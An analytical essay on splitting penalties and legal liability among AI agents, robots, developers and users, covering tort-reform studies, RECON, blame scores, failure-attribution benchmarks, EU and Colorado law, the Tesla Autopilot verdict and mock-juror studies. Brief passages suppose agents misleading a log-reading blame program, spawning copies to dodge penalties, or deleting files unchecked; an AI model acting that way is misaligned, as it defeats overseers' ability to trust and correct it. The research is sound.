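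*Accidental Death and the Rule of Joint and Several Liability* (Carvell, Currie and MacLeod, 2009) studied US death certificates from 1981 to 2004. It left out car accidents, which many other laws affect, and drug overdoses, which rarely lead to lawsuits. The remaining causes of death included falls, drowning, suffocation and fires.

Reform reduced the rate of these deaths by 2.8%, or by 3.4% after adjusting for other legal reforms. If every state had adopted the reform, about 1,400 to 1,700 fewer people would have died each year. The reduction was larger, at about 4.6%, for reforms in force for more than five years. It was concentrated among children under six and people over 64, with no clear effect on working-age adults.

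Several checks suggest that people were preventing accidents, not just treating the injured better. Deaths outside hospitals fell by a similar amount, but overdoses and car deaths did not fall. The death rate also did not change significantly in the two years before a reform.

In the version published in 2012, Carvell and colleagues explain the result by how rich defendants behave in court. Under the old rule, a rich defendant gains little by proving that someone without money was also at fault. After reform, each percentage point of fault it can place on someone else reduces the damages it owes, so it brings that person into court. The person can't pay damages but still loses time and money by appearing, which is a new reason to be careful. The domino effect could also contribute, since several liability leads a defendant with moderate assets to take more care, but the study did not separate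 the two explanations.

The earlier *Tort Reform and Accidental Deaths* (Rubin and Shepherd, 2007) linked several other reforms to fewer deaths between 1981 and 2000, but Carvell and colleagues report that it found no significant effect of reforming joint and several liability. They attribute the difference from their own result mainly to the fact that it included overdoses, which were rising quickly, and did not allow for separate trends in each state. Excluding overdoses and allowing for state trends both seem reasonable, but an effect of about 3% that depends on those choices is not very secure. Fewer deaths also don't prove that the reformed rule is more efficient, because Carvell and colleagues did not measure what the extra care cost.

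### Working beside a careless person

These studies give little direct guidance on AI penalties, because the main explanation for the fall in deaths depends on defendants bringing one another to court. The limited-solvency model is more useful because a designer can't subtract points from a warehouse worker or another company's robot, so either one is like Row. Applying the model to penalties and the examples that follow are both inferences.

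Suppose a worker often leaves a trolley in the corridor, which causes 4 points of delay. If a robot then brings in a shelf, the delay rises to 10. The designer considers the worker 60% responsible for the total. The robot could prevent 6 points of delay by taking a detour, which is worthwhile if it loses fewer than 6 points elsewhere.

| What happens to the worker's share | Robot's charge for entering | Takes a detour costing 5? | Takes a detour costing 8? |
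|---|---|---|---|
| The designer drops it | 4 | No | No |
| The robot pays it | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| The designer uses a difference charge | 6 | Yes | No |
| Best for the workplace | – | Yes | No |

Dropping the worker's share makes the robot too careless. The problem grows with the worker's share of the fault, because a larger share for the worker leaves a smaller one for the robot. If the designer considered the worker 90% responsible, the robot would receive a penalty of only 1 point for adding 6 points of delay. It would then take the least care around the most careless people, much as the Nebraska county owed less because the murderers' conduct was so bad.

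Charging the robot for the worker's share makes it too cautious. It gives up 8 points to prevent 6, and it may avoid places where careless people work, even when they need its help. But if the robot is also charged for the trolley's 4 points of delay even when the robot is elsewhere, those points no longer affect its choice of route, though it gains by stopping the worker from leaving the trolley there. It might move the trolley, which would be useful, or keep the worker out of the corridor, which would not. The robot that took the sushi off the conveyor belt had the same kind of incentive.

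The difference charge gives the right answer because it treats the worker's behaviour as fixed. If the trolley alone blocked the whole corridor, the robot's charge would be zero. That would also be right, because a detour would prevent nothing, as with the lodge that lightning would have burned down anyway. Charging the robot nothing doesn't weaken the worker's reason to be careful, because the worker never faced the penalty.

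With two or more robots, the designer could follow Staniforth and divide the worker's share among them in proportion to their fault. If two robots were 10% and 40% responsible for a blockage with a 10-point penalty, and a worker was 50% responsible, the robots would lose 2 and 8 points. The full penalty would then be deducted from the robots' rewards. But if either robot's absence would have kept the corridor open, the first robot would still lose only 2 points for a blockage it could have prevented.

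No version of the penalty makes the worker more careful, and a very careful robot could make the worker less careful. If robots always go round the trolley, the worker has less reason to move it. Carvell and colleagues describe a similar problem on building sites, where a subcontractor takes less care if the main contractor supervises closely.

The reasons for vicarious liability apply more closely when one AI agent directs others. Suppose a lead agent starts ten helpers to finish a job, and the helpers stop running before anyone notices the harm. The designer can no longer penalise the helpers but can charge the lead agent for everything they did. This would also remove the advantage an agent can gain under a standard of care by starting extra copies of itself. Charging an agent for the conduct of another company's robot makes less sense, because the agent can't direct that robot.

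### A cap on the penalty

A designer may limit how many points an agent can lose, perhaps to keep one bad run from dominating its training. The cap works like a defendant's limited assets, because once the agent's charge reaches the cap, further harm doesn't increase it.

Suppose Column is an AI agent whose penalty can't exceed 1,500 points, and Row is a firm that the designer can't charge. Under a full charge, the agent dumps 50 units, just as the firm with assets of 1,500 did. Under a proportional split, it dumps 20. A difference charge does better than either. It leaves out the 833 of damage that Row would have caused alone, so an agent that dumps 10 units is charged 367 and keeps 83 of its gain. If it dumped 50, it would reach the cap and lose 250 overall.

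| Charge | Smallest cap at which the agent holds back | Agent then dumps | Combined benefit minus damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional split | 917 | 20 | 417 |
| Difference charge | 1,167 | 10 | 500 |
| Full charge | 2,000 | 10 | 500 |

Without a cap, the agent would make the same choice under the full charge and the difference charge. With a cap, Row's 833 uses up part of the full charge before the agent acts.

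A designer who can measure only total damage can't use a difference charge, but can scale down the full charge instead of capping it. Charging the agent 45% of the damage would keep the charge for dumping 50 units at 1,500, and every extra unit would add to the charge. The agent would then dump about 27 units, for a combined value of 261 instead of −833.

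## How have penalties been divided among AI agents in experiments?

Few experiments have tried these charges on AI agents. Rustagi and Saisubramanian's work with the blocked corridor is the closest to the problem here. They divided a penalty among robots with a method called RECON (Reward Estimation using Counterfactual Neighbors). Other researchers have compared ways of scoring blame without training agents on the scores, or have measured how often a program can identify the agent that caused a failure.

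### How RECON divides a penalty

Each robot has its own task, and no robot's movements or task reward depend on what the others do. The only link between them is a joint penalty for harm they cause together. A central program handles that penalty in four steps:

1. Each robot plans the best way to do its task, ignoring side effects.
2. A monitor examines the plans together and calculates the joint penalty. It needs a model of which situations are harmful and how bad they are, which the designer can supply or the monitor can learn from human feedback.
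3. If the penalty is above a set tolerance, a "blame resolver" divides it among the robots.
4. Each robot plans again, taking its share into account.

To divide the penalty, the blame resolver calculates how the harm would have changed if one robot had been in a different situation. It varies only the features that robots can alter and that affect the harm, such as the size of the shelf a robot is carrying. It keeps the robot's position the same, because moving the robot wouldn't show how much carrying a large shelf contributed to the harm. It also excludes situations that the robot could never have reached.

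Let R be the joint penalty, L the lowest penalty this robot could have brought about by itself, and M the highest joint penalty possible in any situation. The robot's blame score is

b = ½ × (M + R − L)

and its charge is

R × (b ÷ the sum of all the robots' scores)

The published formula also adds a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero. RECON is a split charge because the charges always add up to R, and each robot's share is weighted by its power to reduce the harm. The term R − L is a difference charge in which "otherwise" means the robot's best alternative.

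Suppose the highest possible penalty is 10 and the actual penalty is 6. Robot A could have removed all 6 points, and robot B could have removed none. A's score is ½ × (10 + 6) = 8 and B's is ½ × (10 + 0) = 5. A therefore receives 6 × 8/13, or about 3.7, of the penalty, and B receives about 2.3.

### Why a blameless robot still pays

B receives part of the penalty because the formula adds M to both robots' scores before dividing it. Without M, the scores would be 6 and 0, and A would receive all of it. Rustagi and Saisubramanian added M because R − L is negative when every alternative open to a robot would have made the harm worse. Adding M and halving the result keeps every score between 0 and M.

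This also makes the charges more equal. If no robot's R − L is negative, every score lies between half of M and M, so no robot's charge can be more than twice another's. The table applies the formula to cases where one robot could have removed all the harm and the others could have removed none.

| Robots | Joint penalty (highest possible is 10) | Charge for the robot that could have removed it | Charge for each other robot |
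|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 6.67 | 3.33 |
| 2 | 6 | 3.69 | 2.31 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| 25 | 6 | 0.38 | 0.23 |

In the last row, the 24 robots that could do nothing together receive 94% of the penalty. Rustagi and Saisubramanian say that robots already making their best efforts are penalised less than the others, which is true here, but the difference is small.

Charging the blameless robots could also change their routes. Each robot plans alone, so RECON attaches the charge to that robot's own situation, such as being in the corridor with a small shelf. Judging from the formula, a robot with an equally quick route elsewhere would then avoid the corridor, even though its presence there does no harm.

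### Why the size of the charge hardly matters in RECON

Krakovna and colleagues have an agent weigh its side-effect penalty against its task reward. In RECON, each robot instead finds the plans that do its task as well as possible, or within an allowed margin of that, and then chooses the one with the lowest penalty.

Multiplying every charge by ten would therefore leave the robots' plans unchanged. For a fixed group of robots, a full charge is a multiple of an even split, so the two would produce the same plans. Splitting can't weaken the incentive as it did in the landfill, because no robot compares its share of the harm with what it would gain by causing it. This too is an inference, but it means RECON's results can't settle whether a designer should split the penalty or charge it in full.

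In RECON, a situation's charge matters only relative to the charges for other situations. The charges come from the robots' original plans, so they don't account for new harms that may arise when several robots change their plans at once. Rustagi and Saisubramanian therefore also tested versions that train a predictor to estimate the charge in situations the original plans never reached. One of these versions includes the blame resolver's hypothetical alternatives in the training data.

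### Three simulations and two robots

The simulations covered three settings:

- Underwater robots collected chemical samples, and several of them carrying samples near coral could damage it.
- Kitchen robots cooked soup and had to keep food away from smelly rubbish bins.
- Warehouse robots carried shelves through narrow corridors that people also used.

Each setting had five different layouts. The harm grew with the logarithm of the number of robots involved, since an eleventh robot makes little difference to a corridor that ten already block. The first robot adds the most harm under this formula, which fits poorly with the paper's assumption that a robot alone does little or no harm.

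Rustagi and Saisubramanian compared RECON with robots that had no penalty, with a difference reward, and with a version of the method from *Be Considerate*, which makes each agent take some account of others. When half of the robots replanned, less harm remained with RECON and its variants than with the other methods in all three settings. RECON's calculations were slower but still manageable, taking 12.4 minutes with 100 warehouse robots, compared with 10.0 minutes for the difference reward.

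The physical test used two small wheeled robots making deliveries on an indoor map.

| Method | Harmful states encountered |
|---|---|
| No penalty | 40.3% |
| Difference reward | 38.9% |
| Considerate reward | 46.8% |
| RECON with a predictor | 10.3% |

The considerate robots did worse than robots with no penalty. Rustagi and Saisubramanian think the joint penalty was too small to make each robot cautious when there were only a few robots.

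RECON's lead is large compared with the variation between runs, which was 5 to 7 percentage points for each method. But the lead may not come from how RECON divides the penalty. The version of RECON on the physical robots included the predictor, and the paper describes no predictor for the other methods. In addition, the printed formula for the difference reward subtracts the highest penalty among a robot's alternatives, while RECON subtracts the lowest. If that isn't a misprint, the experiment didn't test the difference charge that economists recommend.

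The experiments didn't include an even split, a plain full charge or a Shapley share. Rustagi and Saisubramanian judged the Shapley share too slow to calculate for hundreds of agents. All the robots cooperated with the central program, so the results don't show how RECON would work with agents that serve different users or that could gain by acting together. No people took part, so the results also don't show what happens when someone leaves a trolley in the way or becomes careless because the robots are careful.

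### Five ways to score blame

Triantafyllou and colleagues compared five blame scores for agents that fail to reach the best joint result:

- **Marginal contribution** is the improvement one agent could have made alone.
- The **Shapley value** is the Shapley share, applied to the improvements the agents could have made.
- The **Banzhaf index** averages the improvement an agent would add to each possible group of the other agents, with equal weight for each group.
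- **Max-efficient rationality** assigns as much blame as it can without blaming any group for more than that group could have improved.
- **Average participation**, their own proposal, takes each group's possible improvement, divides it equally among the members who can make a difference, and averages the results over all groups.

One test was a game with four agents. At each step, the group gains a point if enough agents move to the lower level and loses a point otherwise. All four always move to the upper level. The score definitions imply the following totals, as percentages of the group's loss.

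| Score | One agent would be enough | Two needed | Three needed | All four needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal contribution | 400% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Max-efficient rationality | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Shapley value | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Banzhaf index | 50% | 150% | 150% | 50% |
| Average participation | 100% | 73% | 33% | 7% |

Marginal contribution assigns no blame when two or more agents had to act together to prevent the loss, just as the three robots in the corridor received no difference charge. Only the Shapley value gives shares that always add up to the loss.

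### When doing better brings more blame

The Shapley value has a different weakness, which matters more for a penalty. Suppose two robots must carry a table through the same door. They earn 10 points if both use the wide door, 4 if both use the narrow one, and nothing if they choose different doors. Robot B always goes to the narrow door.

| Robot A's choice | Points earned | A's Shapley blame | B's Shapley blame | A's marginal contribution |
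|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide door | 0 | 2 | 8 | 4 |
| Narrow door | 4 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

A sensibly follows B to the narrow door, and the team earns 4 points instead of nothing. But A's Shapley blame rises from 2 to 3, because A is now also partly responsible for the team not using the wide door. If A's penalty depended only on this score, A would be penalized less for going to the wide door and letting the delivery fail. Marginal contribution compares A's choice with the best response to what B actually does, so A's blame falls to zero.

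Triantafyllou and colleagues proved that some conflict of this kind is unavoidable. No score can meet all four of these conditions:

- The blame adds up to the loss.
- Agents that affect the result equally receive equal blame.
- An agent that never affects the result receives none.
- An agent's blame doesn't rise when it changes its behaviour and the result improves or stays the same.

The Shapley value meets the first three conditions but not the last, while marginal contribution meets all but the first. A designer who wants to change behaviour needs the last condition most, and can give up the first because there is no victim to compensate.

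A second experiment confirmed the problem. One agent steered across a grid with hazards that it sometimes misjudged, while another could overrule it but was penalized for doing so. The second agent used a model of the first to decide when to intervene, and it did best when that model was accurate. Marginal contribution and average participation assigned it the least blame when the model was accurate, but the Shapley value and the Banzhaf index did not.

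The evaluator may also be unsure how the agents behave. Triantafyllou and colleagues argue that this uncertainty should never increase an agent's blame. They call this principle Blackstone consistency, after the jurist who thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Calculating Shapley values from a best guess about the agents' behaviour usually blamed at least one agent too much, and the error grew with the uncertainty. Using the lowest blame consistent with the evidence avoided this but left more of the loss unassigned. Blame based on marginal contribution fell to zero for every agent even when the uncertainty was fairly small.

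### Can a program tell which agent was responsible?

RECON's monitor starts with a model of the harm, and Triantafyllou and colleagues could calculate what would have happened under any other behaviour. But designers of agents built on language models often have only a log of what the agents wrote and did. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark, Who&When, to measure how well a language model can find the responsible agent in such a log.

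The Who&When dataset contains logs of 184 failed attempts by 127 groups of agents to answer practical questions. Three experts spent about 84 hours in total identifying each log's decisive error, meaning the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Zhang and colleagues tested three methods on these logs, and the best accuracy was 53.5% for naming the agent that made the error and 14.2% for naming the exact step.

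Accuracy has since improved. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) removes irrelevant parts of the log before a model judges it. *DeFA* (2026) traces how each step used information from earlier ones. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) traces how an error spreads and looks for agents stuck in repetitive loops.

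| Source | Logs | Right agent | Exact step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Who&When, all | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* | Who&When, all | 72.3% | 50.0% |
| *DeFA* | Who&When, all | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Liao and colleagues | Who&When, hand-built system | 74.1% | 32.8% |
| Liao and colleagues | Who&When, automatically built systems | 66.7% | 50.0% |
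| *DeFA* | Who&When Pro, text | 85.4% | 80.3% |

For comparison, random guessing identifies the right agent in 12% of the logs from the hand-built system and 29% of the others. Long logs remain difficult. The method in *DeFA* found the exact step in only 17.2% of Who&When logs with 33 to 130 steps.

A designer might need a verdict after every training run, so the amount of computation matters too. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) gives the model only the steps linked to the final result by handovers between agents and repeated content. In its main tests, this method found the exact step at fault slightly more often than the most accurate rival while processing 66% to 90% less text.

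### What the accuracy figures measure

Scores on Who&When measure agreement with the experts, who were unsure about 15% to 30% of their own initial labels. The labels in Who&When Pro are more certain. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) explains that Who&When Pro's creators replayed recorded runs and inserted one error, so they knew where each failure began. A single inserted error may be easier to find than mistakes that several agents made naturally, which could partly explain the higher scores on Who&When Pro.

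These benchmarks also simplify responsibility. Who&When assigns each failure to one agent, and *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) also scores a method by whether it names the one agent in the label. Choosing the earliest decisive error leaves no blame for a later agent that should have caught it. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) introduced a benchmark that accepts more than one valid explanation of a failure, but accepting several explanations doesn't divide the blame between agents.

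Exactly one agent acts at each step in Who&When, so the benchmark has no cases of agents acting at the same time, such as two robots entering a corridor together. It also covers only failed tasks, but a side effect can occur even when every agent succeeds at its own task.

An accuracy of 72% would weaken a penalty noticeably. Suppose a harm is worth 10 points, and the designer deducts them from whichever agent the program names. The agent that causes the harm would lose 7.2 points on average, and the innocent agents together would lose 2.8. Raising the deduction to 13.9 points would restore the responsible agent's average loss to 10, much as higher damages can make up for injurers who escape liability. But it would also raise the innocent agents' combined average loss to 3.9.

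Agents might also learn to mislead the program, since they write much of the log it reads. These calculations and this risk are inferences, because the benchmarks use fixed logs from agents that had no reason to hide their mistakes. The closest test of learning from such verdicts used them as advice. *DeFA* reports that giving its diagnoses to a system that rewrites agents' instructions raised accuracy on spreadsheet tasks by an average of 9 percentage points, compared with using the system's usual analysis.

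### Rerunning events or reading one log

With most of these methods, researchers only reason about what would have happened if an agent had acted differently. Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that anyone who blames a failure on something in an agent's history should test the claim by freezing the run partway through, changing only the history that the agent sees, and letting the agent continue.

A simulation continued from a saved copy can diverge from the original run even when nothing has been deliberately changed. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 moments from a simulation in which tools sometimes failed at random, then continued from each one. The copies diverged from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when they failed 20% of the time. The saved files left out the simulation's place in its sequence of random numbers, and restoring it removed every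 difference. The final grade was the same in all 24 cases, so checking only the outcome would have missed the problem. A designer who calculates difference charges by rerunning a simulation needs to restore its place in the random sequence too, or an agent could be penalized for bad luck.

Jiang, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, calculate Shapley shares without rerunning anything. Their program traces each part of the final output back through the log to find which agents' work it depended on, then calculates the shares from those links. In one of their examples, agent B finds a key piece of evidence and agent E turns it into the answer. Agent C rewrites the evidence, but E doesn't need the rewritten version. B and E therefore each receive half the credit, and C receives none.

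In a test with three agents answering medical questions, this method required 85.7% fewer calls to a language model than working through every combination of agents, and it produced similar rankings. But in some larger groups, an agent credited with a small share of the output could still cause a large drop in performance when it went wrong. A designer who used these shares to divide a penalty could penalize such an agent too little.

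Tomašev and colleagues suggest charging some agents before any harm has to be divided. In their example, agents share a database, and repetitive entries make it slower and less accurate for everyone. Each agent would pay a fee to add an entry, and the fee would be much higher for an entry that was 95% redundant than for a new and verifiable one. This resembles a charge for marginal harm, since the fee depends on what the entry adds to the existing contents. They did not test the fee, and they note that it would need a way to estimate the value of information for each kind of problem.

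## How do today's laws and jurors divide harm done by AI systems?

When an AI system harms someone, a court can order only people and companies to pay. Often several of them could be liable, such as the company that built the system, the company that deployed it and the person who gave it instructions. Lawmakers in the European Union and Colorado have recently chosen different rules for dividing the loss among them.

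### Europe lets the victim collect everything from one company

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products, however careful they were. It counts software as a product but doesn't cover free and open-source software supplied outside a business. Member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products first sold or put into service from that day.

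Under EU law, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. Courts must consider whether the product can keep learning after it is sold, and the foreseeable effects of other products that people can be expected to use with it. The manufacturer and the maker of a faulty component are both liable. If the manufacturer is based outside the EU, the importer is liable too. When two or more companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can hold them jointly and severally liable.

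Suppose a delivery robot injures a pedestrian because of faulty navigation software, which the robot's maker bought from another company. The pedestrian can collect the full €100,000 loss from either company. If a careless cyclist also contributed to the accident, the two companies still owe the pedestrian the full amount. A court may reduce that amount only if the pedestrian was partly at fault.

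The company that pays can seek repayment from the other under national law, with one exception. If the software company was a small business when it sold the software, the robot maker can agree by contract to give up this right. The pedestrian can still sue the software company. The waiver protects small suppliers from ruin, though it presumably also gives them less reason to be careful.

Victims also get some help with proof. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult for the pedestrian to prove that the software was defective or that the defect caused the injury, the pedestrian only has to show that the disputed point is likely. The court must then presume it, and the company has to disprove it. The Supreme Court of California similarly shifted the burden of proof to the two quail hunters. This help could matter a great deal for AI systems, because even programs designed to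 find the agent at fault in a complete log often identify the wrong one.

### Colorado divides the loss by fault

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) concerns automated tools that influence important decisions about people, such as who gets a job, a loan or a place to live. Governor Jared Polis signed it on 14 May 2026 to replace a broader 2024 law. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) noted that a pending lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay it.

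Most of the act requires companies to disclose how they use such tools, and only the state's attorney general can enforce those duties. One section covers lawsuits under existing discrimination laws in which a tool materially influenced an unlawful decision. The court must divide fault between the tool's developer and its deployer, the company that used it, according to their relative fault. The act does not add any joint and several liability beyond what existing law allows.

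Suppose an employer's screening tool unlawfully rejects a disabled applicant, who wins $100,000. The court finds the developer 60% at fault and the employer 40%. Unless another law makes them jointly liable, the applicant can collect $60,000 from the developer and $40,000 from the employer. If the developer is bankrupt, the applicant loses the $60,000.

Under the act, a developer is liable only if the deployer used the tool in a way that the developer intended, advertised or agreed to. So an employer that used a tool sold for planning shifts to choose new staff could not hold the developer liable. The act doesn't settle whether the employer would then owe the whole loss or only its own share.

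The act also cancels contract terms that make one company cover liability for the other's discriminatory conduct. Otherwise, a powerful developer could require every customer to pay the developer's share, and dividing the loss by fault would give the developer no reason to improve its tool. Both companies may still buy insurance.

| | EU directive | Colorado act |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Injury, damage to private property, loss of private data | Unlawful discrimination |
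| Who may have to pay | Manufacturers, component makers, importers and some other suppliers | Developers and deployers |
| Most the victim can collect from one company | The whole loss | That company's share, unless existing law allows more |
| Who bears a bankrupt company's share | The other liable companies | The victim, unless existing law allows more |
| Contracts that move the cost between companies | Mostly left to national law, with protection for small software suppliers | Void if they cover a company's own discriminatory conduct |

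Both rules split the charge, but they give one company different amounts of reason to supervise another. A European robot maker might have to pay for its software supplier's mistakes, so it has a reason to test the software before installing it. A Colorado employer has less reason to test a screening tool, since the developer's share of the fault usually stays with the developer. The employer still has some reason, because carelessly choosing a bad tool would add to its own fault.

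No American jurisdiction has enacted strict liability specifically for AI products, according to Nguyen and colleagues. Courts therefore handle most injuries involving AI under each state's ordinary rules, as a court in Florida did after a fatal car crash.

### A driver and his car

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida. The car had Autopilot, which helps with steering and speed but requires the driver to keep watching the road. McGee dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and injuring Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it.

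In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. McGee was not a defendant because he had already settled with the victims in a separate case (Marquette University Law School, *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla*, 2025). The jury valued the losses at $59 million for Benavides Leon's parents and $70 million for Angulo, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025). The jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant instead of compensating a victim.

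| Millions of dollars | Total | McGee's share (67%) | Tesla's share (33%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benavides Leon's parents | 59.0 | 39.5 | 19.5 |
| Angulo | 70.0 | 46.9 | 23.1 |
| All compensation | 129.0 | 86.4 | 42.6 |
| Punitive damages | 200.0 | – | 200.0 |
| Compensation and punitive damages | 329.0 | 86.4 | 242.6 |

Tesla owes only a third of the compensation because Florida no longer applies joint and several liability in such cases. The victims bear whatever part of McGee's $86.4 million share his settlement did not cover. They could have collected that part from Tesla under the old rule, which once made Disney pay for Daniel Wood's carelessness.

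The percentages could also change the punitive damages. Before the trial, the two sides agreed to cap these at three times the compensatory damages, but they disagree about which figure to multiply. Michigan Public (2025) reported that Tesla wants to use its own share, while the victims' side wants to use the whole $129 million. Tesla's share is $42.6 million, so its method would set the cap at about $128 million and cut the $200 million punitive award by about $72 million. Using the whole $129 million would set the cap at $387 million and leave the award unchanged.

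Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, ruling that the evidence "more than supported" it, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla appealed, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) still listed the case as pending in August. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the appeals court to overturn the verdict or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*.

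Several business groups support Tesla in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Benavides v. Tesla Inc. Eleventh Circuit* (2026). The victims had argued that the car should have had three more safety features:

- a limit on where drivers could use Autopilot
- a camera to check that the driver was paying attention
- automatic braking for obstacles outside the lane

The business groups reply that none of these was standard in 2019, and that braking for objects beside the road could cause unnecessary stops and rear-end collisions. They also point out that McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's safety features. They argue that if Tesla has to pay, manufacturers will end up paying for the harm reckless customers cause and will stop adding new safety technology.

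Most of this concerns whether the car was defective at all, which the appeal court has to decide. The argument about insurance is a weak objection to how the jury divided the compensation, because an insurer would have paid the whole $129 million and Tesla owes a third of it. It is a stronger objection to the punitive damages, which are much larger than Tesla's share of the loss.

Tesla's 33% reflects how the jury compared its conduct with McGee's, not how much harm its design added. If either an attentive driver or a better-designed car alone would have prevented the crash, a difference charge would be $129 million each for McGee and Tesla. Research on how people compare human and automated drivers doesn't show a clear pattern. Nguyen and colleagues cite one study in which people blamed an automated driver less than a human when both made mistakes, and another in which they blamed automated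 drivers more.

### What happens when jurors want to blame the AI?

The Miami jurors could divide responsibility only between McGee and Tesla, so nobody knows whether any of them would have blamed Autopilot itself. Nguyen and colleagues first let mock jurors assign responsibility to the AI system itself, then removed that option.

They recruited 199 Americans online and gave each of them two of four invented cases:

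- Criminals used a cloned voice to fake a kidnapping.
- A man with kidney problems followed a diet plan that a friend had obtained from an AI system.
- An editor gave an author's unpublished manuscript to an AI system, which leaked it.
- An AI system deleted a business's files, which the victim had failed to back up.

In the first phase, participants divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the user, the deployer and the AI system. Before the second phase, they learned that the law doesn't treat the AI system as a person, then divided the fault among the other three parties. In the third phase, they learned some liability rules and divided the fault again, while a calculator showed how much money each party would owe.

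About 36% of participants blamed the AI system in at least one case. They did so most often in the manuscript and deleted-files cases, where the researchers had made the deployer one of the causes. One participant put 65% of the fault for the deleted files on the system because it hadn't checked with anyone first. Another put 35% on the system, but reasoned that the system could delete files only because the deployer allowed it to. People who thought of everyday AI systems as having plans or feelings were hardly more likely than others to blame the system.

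Three participants gave identical answers about the manuscript in the first phase and then moved the system's 15% in different ways.

| | Victim | Deployer | User | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First phase, all three participants | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Second phase, participant A | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Second phase, participant B | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Second phase, participant C | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

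Participant A moved the system's whole share to the deployer. Participant B increased the other three shares in proportion. Participant C more than doubled the victim's share and reduced the deployer's, although nothing about the case had changed.

Nguyen and colleagues call it "blame leakage" when the system's share moves to the victim or the user, and they measured it against two standards. Under the first, the deployer should take over the system's whole share. Blame leaked in 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the system (73%), and participants B and C both count as leakage. Under the second, the system's share should be spread in proportion, as Staniforth spread the bankrupt doctor's. Blame then leaked in 26 of 95 answers (27%), and only participant C counts.

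The 73% figure is meaningful only if the deployer ought to answer for everything the system does, a position that Nguyen and colleagues describe but don't fully adopt. The 27% figure is better evidence that people get more of the blame when participants can't blame the AI system. But some participants may have changed their minds when asked a second time, and the experiment had no comparison group that could still blame the system in the second round.

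### Do jurors adjust fault to get the victim paid?

Under some liability rules, a small change in fault can greatly change the damages. If a victim who is 50% at fault recovers nothing, a sympathetic juror could assign 49% instead. The third phase tested four such rules, including joint and several liability.

Learning the rule rarely changed the result. Ten of 258 answers (3.9%) crossed the relevant threshold, compared with 3 of 131 among participants who learned only rules without thresholds. None of the four rules had a statistically significant effect on its own. Together they raised the proportion of answers that favoured the victim by 3.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 7.6).

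The few participants who crossed a threshold didn't mention the rule or the money. One reduced the victim's share from 50% to 49% and repeated the earlier reasons. Another raised the deployer's share from 10% to 51%, just enough to make the deployer liable for the user's share as well. This participant had assumed that the deployer promised to keep the manuscript safe, although the case description contained no such promise.

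This experiment is weak evidence about real trials, where jurors meet an injured person and discuss the case together. Nguyen and colleagues cite Best and Donohue's study of real juries, which found that juries were less likely to assign the victim more than half of the fault in states where doing so barred all compensation. That study couldn't show whether the rule caused the difference. The experiment could have, but in many of its answers the fault was too far from the threshold for a small adjustment to matter.

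### Should deployers and users be jointly liable?

Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability when two or more parties deploy or use generative AI without reasonable care and together cause one indivisible harm. Deployers usually have more money than users, so shifting blame to a user may reduce the victim's compensation. The table shows what a victim with a $100,000 loss would recover from the deployer if the user had no money, based on the three participants' second-phase answers.

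| Participant | Several liability | Joint and several liability |
|---|---|---|
| A | $55,000 | $90,000 |
| B | $47,000 | $88,000 |
| C | $30,000 | $75,000 |

Joint and several liability helps the victim in every row, but the victim still recovers $15,000 less under participant C's answer than under participant A's. That difference comes from the blame that leaked to the victim, which this rule can't restore, as Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge. In 23 of the 97 answers that had blamed the system, blame leaked only to the victim.

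They also argue that the rule would be safe to adopt, because the mock jurors seldom blamed an innocent deployer just to make sure the victim was paid. They find precedents in the European Union's directive and in Nevada and Oregon, which generally use several liability but keep joint and several liability for some kinds of pollution.

They concede that the rule could burden small and medium-sized AI companies and slow innovation, but they think it is justified because it gives companies stronger reasons to prevent harm and buy insurance. Their experiment didn't test this, since it measured how jurors assign fault, not how companies respond. Kornhauser and Revesz's landfill example suggests that the rule could also make some small companies less careful, because a company that expects to go bankrupt over its users' mistakes has less reason to avoid its own.

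Another approach would prevent the leakage by adding the AI system's share of fault to the deployer's, as vicarious liability adds an employee's share to the employer's. Nguyen and colleagues describe a Pennsylvania case in which a jury put 19% of the fault on an employee and 45% on the employer. The court added the two, and the total of 64% passed the state's 60% threshold for joint and several liability. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that treating AI systems like employees would also remove one reason to replace staff with software, since a company couldn't escape liability that way.

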